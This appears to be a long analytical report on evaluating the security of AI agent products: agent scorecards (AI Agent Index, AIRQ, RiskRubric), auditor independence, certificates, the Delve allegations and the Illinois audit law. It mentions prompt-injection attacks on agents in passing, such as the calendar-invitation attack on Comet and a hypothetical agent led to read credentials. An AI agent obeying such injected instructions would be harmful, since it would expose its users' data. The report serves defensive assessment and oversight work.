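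The counts also ignore severity. A confirmed answer about the log counts as much as one about approval, although customers have far more reason to worry about approval. It's simpler to report the critical questions separately, as three confirmed and one contradicted, than to give them extra weight, because readers would then have to argue about whether approval should count double or triple. The *Atlas* similarly says of its own list that a system with one powerful tool may be riskier than one with dozens of minor weaknesses.

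Two reviewers may also disagree about whether an answer is specific enough. If a stricter reviewer marked two of the mail assistant's stated-only answers as unanswered, the written-answer rate would fall to 13/18, or 72%, which would lower a B to a C for a product without the cap. The "not applicable" verdict can shift the rate further. A lenient reviewer who applied it to all three unanswered questions would report 15/15, or 100%.

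Clearer questions should reduce such disagreements. AACSB's *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) observes that marking criteria which produce inconsistent scores from AI often do so with human markers too, and that one cause is criteria that ask about two things at once. The evidence comes from students' work, but a security reviewer faces much the same problem with a question about both incoming attacks and outgoing leaks. Two reviewers can also mark the answers separately and publish any verdicts they still disagree on.

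Small makers can fairly complain about the cost of answering questionnaires. A large company can assign someone to the job full time, but at a small one the engineer who writes and fixes the code may also have to fill in the forms. The designers of Cyber Essentials faced this problem and chose self-assessment with outside validation. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that existing assessments could be prohibitively expensive, whereas the scheme could offer its kind of assessment at a fixed price.

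The reviewer can help small makers by accepting short answers and settings exports, and by asking fewer questions about simple products. Goli likewise argues that an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the same records as one that can move money. But the reviewer should hold a dangerous product to the same standard whatever the size of its maker, because a stranger can misuse a five-person company's mail assistant as easily as a large company's.

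### Do written answers predict breaches?

Insurers have collected security questionnaires for years, and they also know which customers later make claims. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan, whose businesses include insurance broking, matched organisations' answers with cyber claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021.

For each question, the analysts divided the likelihood of an incident among organisations that answered "no" by the likelihood among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 would mean that the "no" group was twice as likely to have an incident. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across an organisation's systems. The ratio for running a phishing exercise at least once a year was 1.76.

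Some answers were almost no help in predicting incidents. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is among the measures that insurers demand most often. Marsh McLennan's three questions about where organisations used it had ratios of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. The two ratios below 1 mean that organisations answering "yes" had incidents slightly more often. Organisations that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

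The high ratio for secure settings needs caution because about 96% of organisations answered "yes" to that question. The comparison depends on the remaining 4%, who may have neglected many other things. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation and acknowledges that the controls are correlated in practice. Its figures therefore show which answers are associated with fewer incidents, but not how many incidents a company would avoid by adopting one control.

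Later results suggest asking how thoroughly a company uses a control. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that for each 25% increase in the share of computers with attack-detection software, the likelihood of a breach was a further 10% lower. Organisations whose multi-factor authentication resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker versions. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) explains that nearly every organisation now uses multi-factor authentication, so answering "yes" no longer distinguishes the careful ones. The question "Do you require approval?" could become just as uninformative for agent products once every maker requires approval for some action.

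Supporters of Cyber Essentials cite a much larger effect. According to the NCSC brochure, companies with the scheme's controls are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). Organisations that choose to apply may already have been more careful than the rest. The 92% figure also doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of answering questions about them.

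These studies cover ordinary company networks, not agent products. Marsh McLennan also excluded free-text answers from its analysis because it needed every answer to be "yes" or "no". It therefore remains unknown whether a maker that can explain in writing how its agent works will have fewer incidents than one that can't.

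## What do public scorecards of agent products measure?

Many agent products have no published security review, and few customers can afford to commission one. Customers can still consult a public scorecard, in which one organisation asks the same questions about many products. The AI Agent Index lists what makers have disclosed about their agents. AIRQ turns public documents and security research into a risk score, and RiskRubric grades AI systems largely by attacking them. The Index and AIRQ both cover Comet, the AI browser that Trail of Bits audited, so readers can compare how they treat it.

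### What makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five work mainly in a browser or on a device, and 13 are platforms on which companies build their own agents. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields on subjects such as price, memory, which actions need approval and who has tested it.

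Their evidence came from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers. They opened accounts where they could and looked at the interface, but they ran no experiments. They would record a manual's claim that an agent asks before making a payment, for example, without testing it. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code.

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and most of the gaps concerned safety. Eight fields per product cover safety measures, testing and known incidents. Of these 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Business platforms lacked information for 66% of their safety fields, browser agents for 60% and chat assistants for 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, and Manus had information in only one.

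Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of the agent itself as well as of the model inside it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists these four among 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. The other nine also act with little supervision but have no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Even the count of four may be too high. Claude Code's entry cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in its fields on internal evaluations and outside testing. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system, and this one covers the model rather than the product, although it includes tests of agentic misuse and tool use. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated system cards.

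The companies did little to fill the gaps. On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent each company its draft entries and gave it about four weeks to correct them. About 23% replied, and only four of 30 sent substantive comments. The deadline fell just after the holidays, which may have reduced the number of replies.

### "None found" does not mean absent

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A reader skimming the table can easily confuse the two.

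The AI Agent Index lists "None found" under third-party testing for Perplexity's *Comet* browser. Perplexity had hired Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch, but the public account of that work came out on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cut-off date. The entry fairly recorded what the researchers could find, but a customer would have been wrong to conclude from it that nobody had tested Comet.

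A filled field can also mislead readers about how much is known. Staufer and colleagues report that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test of HubSpot's Breeze agents, but that HubSpot gives no method or results. The "testing" field can therefore be filled, but the entry tells a customer almost nothing about the product. Filled fields average 14 words, which is enough to record that a document exists but rarely enough to assess it.

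The Index therefore measures disclosure. It resembles the written-answer rate, except that nobody asked the makers the questions before they published their documents. A maker could fill all eight safety fields by publishing bad results. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code, which has the most complete safety record in the Index, and Manus, which has one of the least complete.

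Disclosure is still worth measuring. If a maker has published nothing about isolation or outside testing, a customer knows to ask about them before signing a contract. Staufer and colleagues also don't combine the fields into a grade, which makes their table harder to misuse.

### How AIRQ builds a score

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) grades 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer-service agents. All three authors list Adversa AI, a security company, as an affiliation. They call the project independent and vendor-neutral, and its contributors include people from NIST, OWASP and Cisco. But an AI security company stands to gain if buyers worry more about agents and follow the report's advice to demand red-team results.

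The method published by Adversa AI has three axes:

- **Attack surface (A, from 1 to 10)** is how easily an attacker could compromise the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, including outside data, memory and tool execution.
- **Blast radius (B, from 1 to 10)** is how much damage a compromised agent could do. Its six factors include running code, reading credentials and acting without approval.
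- **Defence controls (D, from 0 to 15)** gives up to three points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

A chain of AI models collects the public evidence, writes a profile of each agent and calculates the scores. Two more AI stages check the results, and people review anything flagged and approve the final list.

Adversa scores each agent in its documented default configuration. If a maker sells a sandbox as an optional extra, the profile mentions it but the score doesn't change. This is sensible because many customers never change the defaults. For platforms that build agents, however, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so AIRQ and the Index may describe different setups under the same product name.

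The quality of the evidence limits each defence score. A control can earn all three points only if outsiders can check it, for example through published research or open code. A control supported only by the maker's detailed technical documentation earns at most two points, one that Adversa can only infer from the design earns at most one, and one with no evidence earns zero. An agent also gets at most one point for limits on actions if users can bypass approval in one step or permanently exempt a type of command by clicking "always allow".

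Neelou and colleagues report that public evidence supports only 17% of the defence credits they awarded. The other 83% may be for controls that work well, since makers often have unpublished evidence. A reviewer with access to the code could quickly confirm some of them. The figure measures how much outsiders can verify rather than how many defences fail, so it complements the gaps in the Index.

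It is also unclear which defences are hardest to verify. Neelou and colleagues name isolation as one of the least verifiable, but according to the method page, confidence is high in the scores for isolation and monitoring and low in those for input and output filters.

Some of the other findings partly follow from how Adversa built the scores. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But an agent's ability to run commands counts towards both its tool-execution score and its blast radius, so the two would rise together even if the scores didn't reflect real damage. Their finding that 98% of the agents have the lethal trifecta depends less on the weights, because it only requires checking whether each agent has three features.

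### Comet's score, step by step

Adversa combines the three axes into one number:

AIRQ score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The 7 is the level at which Adversa considers defences adequate, and the 5 is the level at which it considers an attack surface meaningful. When D = 7, the fraction equals 1, so the score is B. The score falls below B if defences are weaker and rises above it if they are stronger.

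Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* gives the browser A = 7.24, B = 5.5 and D = 4. Anyone can check these figures, because the profile lists each factor's score and the method page lists the weights. Multiplying B by (7.24 × 4/7 + 5) / (7.24 + 5), which is about 0.747, gives the published score of 4.11.

A higher score is supposed to be better, but if Perplexity halved the damage that a hijacked Comet can do, B would fall to 2.75 and the score to 2.05. The table shows the effects of other changes.

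| Change to Comet's figures | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.11 |
| Blast radius halved | 2.05 |
| All defence points removed | 2.25 |
| Acting without approval scored as more dangerous (3 instead of 2) | 4.39 |
| Credential access cut from 3 to 1, and isolation raised from 0 to 1 | 3.95 |

Halving the possible damage would hurt Comet's rating more than removing every defence it has.

A strict rater might make the change in the fourth row. Adversa's rubric gives 2 points for autonomous actions "with approval gates", but according to the Comet profile, the default version has no per-action approval. A rater who therefore gave Comet 3 points for danger on this factor would improve its overall score.

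The last row shows a repair that a security reviewer might recommend. If Perplexity kept the agent away from most of the user's credentials and earned one point for isolation, its score would go down. It would need two points for isolation to raise its score, which would then be 4.35.

### Does "risk appetite" justify the formula?

Adversa AI says the score expresses the "AI Risk Appetite" that an agent supports, meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when defences match exposure. The score is meant to fall for powerful agents with weak defences and for well-defended agents that can't do much, a fault its *Agent Rankings* page calls "underdeveloped capability".

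It is reasonable for a scorecard to reward capability as well as safety. If it rewarded only safety, the least useful products would rank highest. A company that wants an agent to manage its servers gains nothing from one that can only suggest text, even if that agent is perfectly safe. Between two agents with equally good defences, the company would probably prefer the one that can do more of the job.

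Blast radius measures what an attacker could reach, which is a poor measure of usefulness. An agent gets the maximum for credential access if it can read the login keys and browser profiles on the user's computer, but most jobs don't require that access. Removing it makes the product safer and no less useful, yet the product loses points under the formula unless its defence score rises enough to compensate.

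Adversa sets the bottom of its risk scale by describing a code-completion tool that can't run commands, write files or use the web. Such a tool would have an attack surface and blast radius at or near the minimum of 1. With both at 1, its AIRQ score would be only 1.19 even with perfect defences, and Adversa's published bands label any score below 3 "critical risk".

Neelou and colleagues also advise buyers to value a small blast radius as much as a long list of controls, because containment limits the damage however an attack begins. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the AIRQ score, since a buyer who followed it would often choose an agent with a lower score.

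The composite score therefore can't serve as a security rating. It might help a company that has already decided how much access an agent needs and wants to compare products with similar access. The separate axes, which Adversa publishes for every agent, are more useful. Its quadrants sort agents by attack surface and defence alone: 40% of the agents, including Comet, have a large attack surface and weak defences, while 11% have a large attack surface and strong defences.

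AIRQ's risk labels need checking as well as its scores. In June 2026, the method page listed scores between 4 and 5 as "medium risk", but the August profile of Comet labels a score of 4.11 "high". The profile's labels for the three axes still match the June bands, so Adversa may have changed only the bands for the composite score, or one of the pages may be wrong. Anyone quoting an AIRQ label should include the score and date.

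### The penalty for being studied

Adversa raises an agent's attack-surface scores when researchers have published attacks on it. It adds half a point to a factor for an attack that someone has described but not demonstrated on that agent, and a full point for one demonstrated in a laboratory. The maximum penalty is two points, for a serious catalogued vulnerability, a real incident or an attack that needs no click from the user. A lack of published attacks never lowers the score.

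Suppose two mail assistants have the same flaw, and each has a basic score of 2 for outside data. Researchers spend a month on the popular one and demonstrate an attack that needs no click, so its score rises to 4. Nobody studies the other, so it stays at 2 and appears safer. Neelou and colleagues tell readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked, but their formula still gives the unstudied product a lower score.

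Research can also raise a product's score, since a control with published tests can qualify for the full three defence points. But that depends on researchers publishing attacks that failed.

Comet's profile cites attacks by at least seven outside groups, and Comet has the maximum adjusted score of 5 for both user input and outside data. The evidence for the outside data score is the calendar-invitation attack that Zenity Labs reported. The August profile mentions Perplexity's fix under "blast radius", but the outside data entry still describes the attack as if it still works, and the penalty rules make no allowance for fixed flaws.

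The profile also cites Trail of Bits' pre-launch audit as evidence for Comet's reasoning score of 3. Under Adversa's rules, a red-team report can justify a penalty only if it demonstrates the attack on "this exact build", but the audit tested a version from before July 2025. The profile doesn't show how much of the score, if any, is a penalty. Perplexity got no credit for the audit in the Index because it was unpublished, and once it was public, AIRQ counted it as evidence against Comet. This might discourage makers from publishing their audits.

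Reducing Comet's two maximum scores from 5 to 4 would lower its attack surface score from 7.24 to 6.72 but raise its composite AIRQ score only from 4.11 to 4.15. Penalties matter more for an agent near a quadrant boundary, because a few tenths of a point on the attack surface can move it into another quadrant.

### RiskRubric: grading by attack

The Cloud Security Alliance launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to grade AI models. Software automatically attacks each model and gathers public information about it, and a formula turns the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced that the scheme would expand to agents and MCP servers, on a new platform due in the third quarter of 2026. The tests for agents cover whole tasks, including the tools and memory as well as the model's replies.

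Testing a product with attacks can find faults that no document mentions. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on the impact and likelihood of attacks and on how often they succeed. If the mail assistant sends an invitation to a stranger during a test, that counts against it regardless of what the manual says about approval.

The overall grade covers much more than security. In the new version, security counts for 20% of the grade, down from 25%, while transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and "excessive agency" count for 16% each. These weights will vary somewhat with the type of product. If the formula is a simple weighted average, a product that failed every security test could still score 80 out of 100, so a buyer concerned about security should check the security score separately.

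RiskRubric's excessive agency category, which replaces a small category for reputation, covers whether a system stays within its intended scope. AIRQ takes almost the opposite approach, so an agent that can access far more than its job requires might lose points in RiskRubric and gain them in AIRQ.

The Alliance will also let several organisations run the tests, beginning with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each must keep its raw test records for audit and disclose when it is grading its own or an affiliate's products. Catteddu argues that several testers will catch more flaws than one would. A confidence index will show how many testers contributed to a score, but that number doesn't show whether they tried different attacks, and testers with similar attack lists could all miss the same flaw.

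Testers must also get stable scores when they repeat a test. This is fair, but the easiest way to do it is to send the same attacks every time. Makers can then train their products to resist those attacks without making them safe from an attacker who adapts. A good RiskRubric result therefore shows how the product behaved against those testers' attacks, and readers need to know what the attacks were.

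### One flaw, three scorecards

The mail assistant's missing approval for calendar invitations would look different in each scorecard. If the maker had published its approval policy, a researcher filling in an Index entry would record that invitations need approval. Adversa might award up to two of the three points for limits on actions, because the maker has documented the control. A RiskRubric tester would discover the fault only if an attack involved creating an event with an outside guest.

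| | AI Agent Index | AIRQ | RiskRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Disclosure | Documented design, adjusted for published attacks | Mostly tested behaviour |
| New attacks run for the rating | None | None | Automated |
| Result | Short entries in 45 fields | Three axis scores and a composite | Score out of 100 and a letter grade |
| How a maker could do better without improving security | Publish more documents | Give the agent wider reach | Train it on the testers' attacks |

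Customers can use the Index to see which documents to request, AIRQ's profiles to find known attacks and default settings in one place, and RiskRubric to look for failures that the maker hasn't described. None of the three covers the settings that a particular customer will use.

### Would two raters agree?

Adversa acknowledges that two people could give the same agent different basic scores. It calls the variation "bounded but real" but doesn't quantify it on the method page. Comet's score would rise from 4.11 to 4.39 if a rater changed a single factor by one point, so small disagreements could easily reorder products with similar scores.

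A second researcher reviewed every entry in the Index, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or about 3%. That rate is low, but it comes from one team using one set of instructions, and people tend to agree more when they review an existing answer than when each answers independently.

A maker that published honest evidence of weak defences should score well in the Index and badly in AIRQ, so a low correlation between the two scorecards wouldn't show that either was wrong.

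Comparing the scores with later incidents would be more informative, much as Marsh McLennan's study compared insurance questionnaires with cyber claims. Adversa's own check of its penalties shows only that a factor with a published vulnerability scores higher than a similar factor without one, which is bound to be true because Adversa adds the points itself.

To test whether the scores predict incidents, researchers would have to fix the scores first and count only later incidents. Past incidents already raise an agent's attack surface in AIRQ, so including them would make the scores look better at prediction than they are. Researchers would also need to adjust for how many people use each product and how many are trying to break it, since a popular browser will have more reported incidents than an obscure one with the same flaws. The Index describes agents at the end of 2025 and the AIRQ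 report dates from June 2026, so there has been little time for such incidents to accumulate.

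## What makes a reviewer independent, and what does a certificate add?

Public scorecards don't cover the settings that a particular customer uses, so someone still has to examine the product. That person usually has some connection with the maker, and customers can't tell what it is from the word "independent" in a report. They can find out by asking who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access, who may publish, and whether the reviewer also sells fixes for the problems found. Most of the answers are in documents. For example, an invoice shows who pays, and the contract shows whether the maker can withhold the report.

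The table applies the questions to four arrangements. Perplexity commissioned the Comet audit, Brave's reports about the same browser were unsolicited disclosures, and AIRQ is a rating run by a security vendor. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months, with nearly the same access as its staff.

| Question | Commissioned audit | Unsolicited disclosure | Vendor-run rating | Embedded evaluator |
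|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The maker | The researcher or their employer | The vendor | The maker or an outside funder |
| Who sets the scope? | Maker and reviewer, by contract | The researcher | The vendor | Maker and evaluator, by agreement |
| Who controls access? | The maker | The researcher uses what any customer can reach | The vendor uses public sources | The maker, every day |
| Who may publish? | Often only the maker | The researcher, usually after a delay for repairs | The vendor | Depends on the agreement |
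| Does the reviewer sell the remedy? | Sometimes | Sometimes, or a rival product | Usually | Usually not |

A reviewer's access and freedom to publish can matter more than whether the maker pays for the review. Suppose the mail assistant's maker pays for a review under a contract that lets the reviewer export any setting and publish after 90 days, whatever the findings. That reviewer could find the missing entry in the approval list and tell customers about it. An unpaid reviewer who saw only the files the maker selected might miss the entry, and couldn't warn anyone about it without the maker's permission.

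Researchers who test a product without the vendor's invitation choose what to attack and when to publish, but they can't export the live approval list or read the harness code. They may also work for a competitor of the vendor, as Brave's researchers did.

A vendor that rates products from public sources doesn't need the maker's cooperation either, but the maker can still influence the result. Adversa AI ranks makers' own documentation and official vulnerability registries above independent security labs. When sources conflict, Adversa uses the higher-ranked one and notes the disagreement. In the case of the mail assistant, this rule, if applied literally, would rank the maker's policy that invitations need approval above a lab test showing that they don't. The published attack could still raise the attack-surface score, but the maker would keep credit for a control that doesn't work.

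An embedded evaluator can watch the product change from one release to the next, which a short review doesn't allow. But the evaluator relies on the company's goodwill to keep access to its building and accounts. METR's investigation at OpenAI was a brief example of this arrangement, and OpenAI kept some control over what METR could publish. An agreement for a longer stay should fix the end date, the systems the evaluator may access and the right to publish, so that the company can't change them after an unfavorable finding.

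A reviewer could do well on all five questions and still know little about agents, so customers have to judge the reviewer's competence separately, using the threat model and the evidence in the report.

### What the three main certificates examine

Many makers answer security questions by sending a certificate. It means that an outside body has checked the company against a fixed set of requirements, so the customer doesn't have to. Makers of agent products mostly offer SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

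| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | How an organisation manages its AI work | More than 50 controls for AI agents, in areas from security to effects on society |
| How often | Every year, covering 6 to 12 months of operation | Normally a three-year certificate with yearly checks | Test attacks every quarter |
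| Typical evidence | Samples showing whether controls operated | Policies, risk assessments and records of decisions | Results of the test attacks, alongside an audit |

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is strictly an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, only licensed accounting firms can issue one. "Type II" means that the auditor checked whether controls worked over a period and not just on one day, which makes the report good evidence of the kind described earlier as a record of operation. But it may have little to do with the agent, because the audit could cover only staff accounts, backups and office laptops. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors of AI applications to obtain any SOC 2 report and check whether its scope included AI-specific risks.

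ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Adversa AI describes it as focused on processes, without prescribing technical measures. An auditor can use it to confirm that a company identifies its AI risks, gives each one an owner and reviews them. The company decides what to do about most of the risks.

AIUC-1 comes closest to a security review because it is specific to agents and includes attacks on them. The audit firm Schellman carries out the audits. Its quarterly tests also fit the three-month limit suggested earlier for adaptive tests, although a maker may release a dozen new versions between rounds.

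Customers can learn more from a SOC 2 report by reading beyond the auditor's opinion. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking whether the report covers or excludes the services they depend on, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. If a maker added its mail assistant in March but kept sending customers a report on the previous calendar year, the report would be genuine but wouldn't cover the assistant.

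### How a certified company can ship an agent without a sandbox

A hypothetical company has all three certificates and sells a coding agent that runs commands directly on a programmer's laptop, with the programmer's permissions and no sandbox.

The SOC 2 auditor picks 25 employees who left during the year and finds that the company closed their accounts on time. The auditor also picks 25 code changes and finds that a second engineer approved each one, so the company passes.

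The ISO auditor opens the company's risk register and finds the entry "agent runs a harmful command". The entry has an owner, a score and a decision to accept the risk because a sandbox slowed customers' builds. Management signed the decision and reviewed it six months later. The company has followed its process, so it passes again.

For AIUC-1, testers send the agent hostile instructions. The model refuses them, and the log records each attempt. The company passes a third time.

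A security reviewer then asks the agent to run a small program that tries to open a file of cloud passwords outside the project folder and contact an outside server. Both attempts succeed. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets the model to run such a program will get the passwords, because no other control blocks access to them. Hayum and colleagues include isolation among the ten factors in their security profile for agents because it determines how far the damage from a compromise can spread.

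None of the auditors made a mistake. They checked staff accounts, risk management and the model's responses to certain attacks, but the sandbox would have been part of the harness, which they did not check. The reviewer could have found the gap by asking in writing, "What stops a program that the agent runs from reading files outside the project?" An honest maker would have had to answer "nothing, by default", even though it held all three certificates.

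The company is invented, but Adversa AI likewise warns that an agent can have an AIUC-1 certificate, and so excellent governance behind it, without a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Adversa therefore records certificates separately and says they don't count toward the AIRQ score.

Its rubric doesn't quite keep to this. An agent can earn the third point for monitoring only if it has a certification such as SOC 2 or AIUC-1 on top of its technical measures. If an agent with a large attack surface and six defence points lacked only the certificate for that point, getting one would move it from the "Exposed Giants" quadrant to "Fortified Leaders" without any change to its software.

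### Why certifiers think one review isn't enough

Certifiers can fairly point out that a single security review can't catch later changes. If an engineer removes invitations from the mail assistant's approval list again in January, the October report won't show it, but quarterly tests might catch it. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to verify that significant changes trigger new or updated assessments, and that someone checks each repair after it goes live.

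Audit firms are also reviewed. Firms enrolled in the peer review programme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, must have another reviewer examine their accounting and auditing practice once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Many of the results are public. Secureframe collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that it could confirm do SOC 2 audits. Nobody keeps similar records on the professional testers who attack AI agents, so customers have to rely on the testers' reputation.

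Outside inspection may also improve auditors' work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that PCAOB inspections found significantly fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024 where auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. Those inspections covered public companies' financial audits, so they don't show that SOC 2 audits improved, and something other than inspection could have caused the one-year drop.

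A licensed firm has more to lose from a false report than an anonymous researcher does, but a customer whose mail leaks can't assume that the auditor will pay. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it.

The certifiers' best argument is probably that certificates make products easier to compare. A company choosing between a dozen mail assistants can compare them more easily if all were tested against the same 50 controls than if each was reviewed with a different scope, threat model and level of access. The twelve standard audit questions used for the mail assistant offer the same advantage, but no outside body yet requires makers to answer them.

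Certificates and reviews work best together, because a certificate can give repeated evidence about how the company runs itself and a review can show what the agent does. But a certificate is useless if the auditor didn't do the tests.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the American start-up Delve of helping companies get compliance reports without proper audits. Delve sells software that automates much of the preparation for SOC 2 and similar audits. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, identifies the writer as a former client using the name DeepDelver. According to the article, the writer's main claims were that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its supposedly American auditors were shells for dubious foreign certification companies.

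Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the writer accused Delve of producing identical audit reports and fabricating evidence of security controls. Three customers that make AI products, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, have since said they are moving to rival platforms. Inc. points out that such companies may have unknowingly shown false credentials to their own clients.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it doesn't issue reports. It says independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It also says the board minutes and policies it supplies are templates for customers to edit, not fake evidence, and that reports look alike because companies use the same standards.

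A second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He promised active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had stopped any automation that interacts with auditors' work. But he called many of the claims fabricated or out of context, and blamed an attacker who he said had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen internal data.

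Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which shows that the relationship ended but not why. The Tech and Inc. report accusations and denials, not the findings of a court or regulator, so their articles don't establish the fraud. Kaushik's account of the attack, if true, wouldn't settle the question either, because stolen data can be accurate. For its own ratings, Adversa AI sensibly uses anonymous blogs for leads but never cites them as evidence.

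Delve's own account is enough to raise a question about independence, because the arrangement it describes can weaken an audit even if nobody commits fraud. A customer pays Delve to get through an audit. Delve collects the evidence, gives the auditor access to it through a dashboard and, if the customer wishes, suggests the auditor. An audit firm that wants more work from Delve's network has a reason to be lenient. Delve also describes customers editing a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This could be harmless if the draft only described the customer's systems, but it would be a serious fault if the draft already contained the test results.

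### How accountants look for copied audits

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, thinks the problem goes beyond one company. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms without using the professional judgement that the standards require. The article doesn't name Delve or say how many firms do this.

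Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures across an audit firm's SOC 2 reports are a warning sign that the auditor hasn't responded to each client's own risks. The AICPA calls such work "nonconforming", meaning it breaks the professional standards in an important way.

Audit reports can be comparable without containing the same risk assessments. Delve is right that some overlap is normal, since auditors can ask two companies the same questions and the reports will then share much of their wording. But a mail assistant and a payroll service face different attackers and hold different data, so their risk assessments should differ even when the questions are the same.

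A peer reviewer can't detect copying by reading only one file. The AICPA therefore tells reviewers who find warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting peer reviewers early, from 1 June 2026, when a firm does SOC 2 work. These steps are practical, but a firm whose last peer review was in May 2026 might not face them until 2029.

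Large customers can make the same comparison because they receive SOC 2 reports from many suppliers. If two reports from one audit firm contain the same risk assessment for unrelated products, the customer should ask for the test records. According to Mondaq, a finding of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of companies should also make readers curious rather than reassured.

### What governments ask for

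Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. According to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, Illinois is the first state to mandate independent safety audits of the most powerful AI developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

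Independent auditors in Illinois will check every year whether large frontier developers, the big companies that train the most advanced models, follow their own published plans for catastrophic risks. Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill defines as the developer's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman explains that California and New York already require published plans but have no clear way to verify that developers follow them.

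The Act answers some of the five questions about independence. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it sets requirements for access, reporting, record-keeping and publication, so the developer can't simply withhold an audit it dislikes. The developer still has some influence over the scope, because it writes the protocols that the auditor checks, and a vague protocol is hard to break. The Act limits this influence by listing subjects that the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally.

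Companies with an interest in the audits also influenced the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of trade secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. State senators and the Illinois emergency management agency had also raised concerns. Developers know practical things about audits that lawmakers don't. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but the law doesn't let private citizens sue.

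The Act will change little for most agent products. A small company that builds a mail assistant on someone else's model isn't a large frontier developer. Even if a frontier developer sold the assistant, a stolen inbox wouldn't normally count as a catastrophe, so the framework might not mention approval lists. The auditor will need evidence that the developer keeps its promises, such as records of the tests it said it would run before a release. That could include product evidence only if a promise concerns the product.

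Federal work on standards addresses agent products more directly, though it is less binding. In January 2026, the US government's CAISI asked the public for information about securing AI agents. It asked how threats vary with an agent's tools, its surrounding software and the way a company deploys it, and which protections are mature enough to use. Hayum and colleagues replied that the field lacks mature frameworks for these problems.

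Hayum and colleagues also pointed out that when two companies' agents exchange messages, neither can check whether the other meets the same security standards. A certificate on a website doesn't solve this problem. Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the connection between the agents, but it doesn't verify which model the other agent runs or how its maker built it. Hayum and colleagues want CAISI to help develop open standards for verifying agents' identities. An agent could then at least take the other maker's reputation into account.

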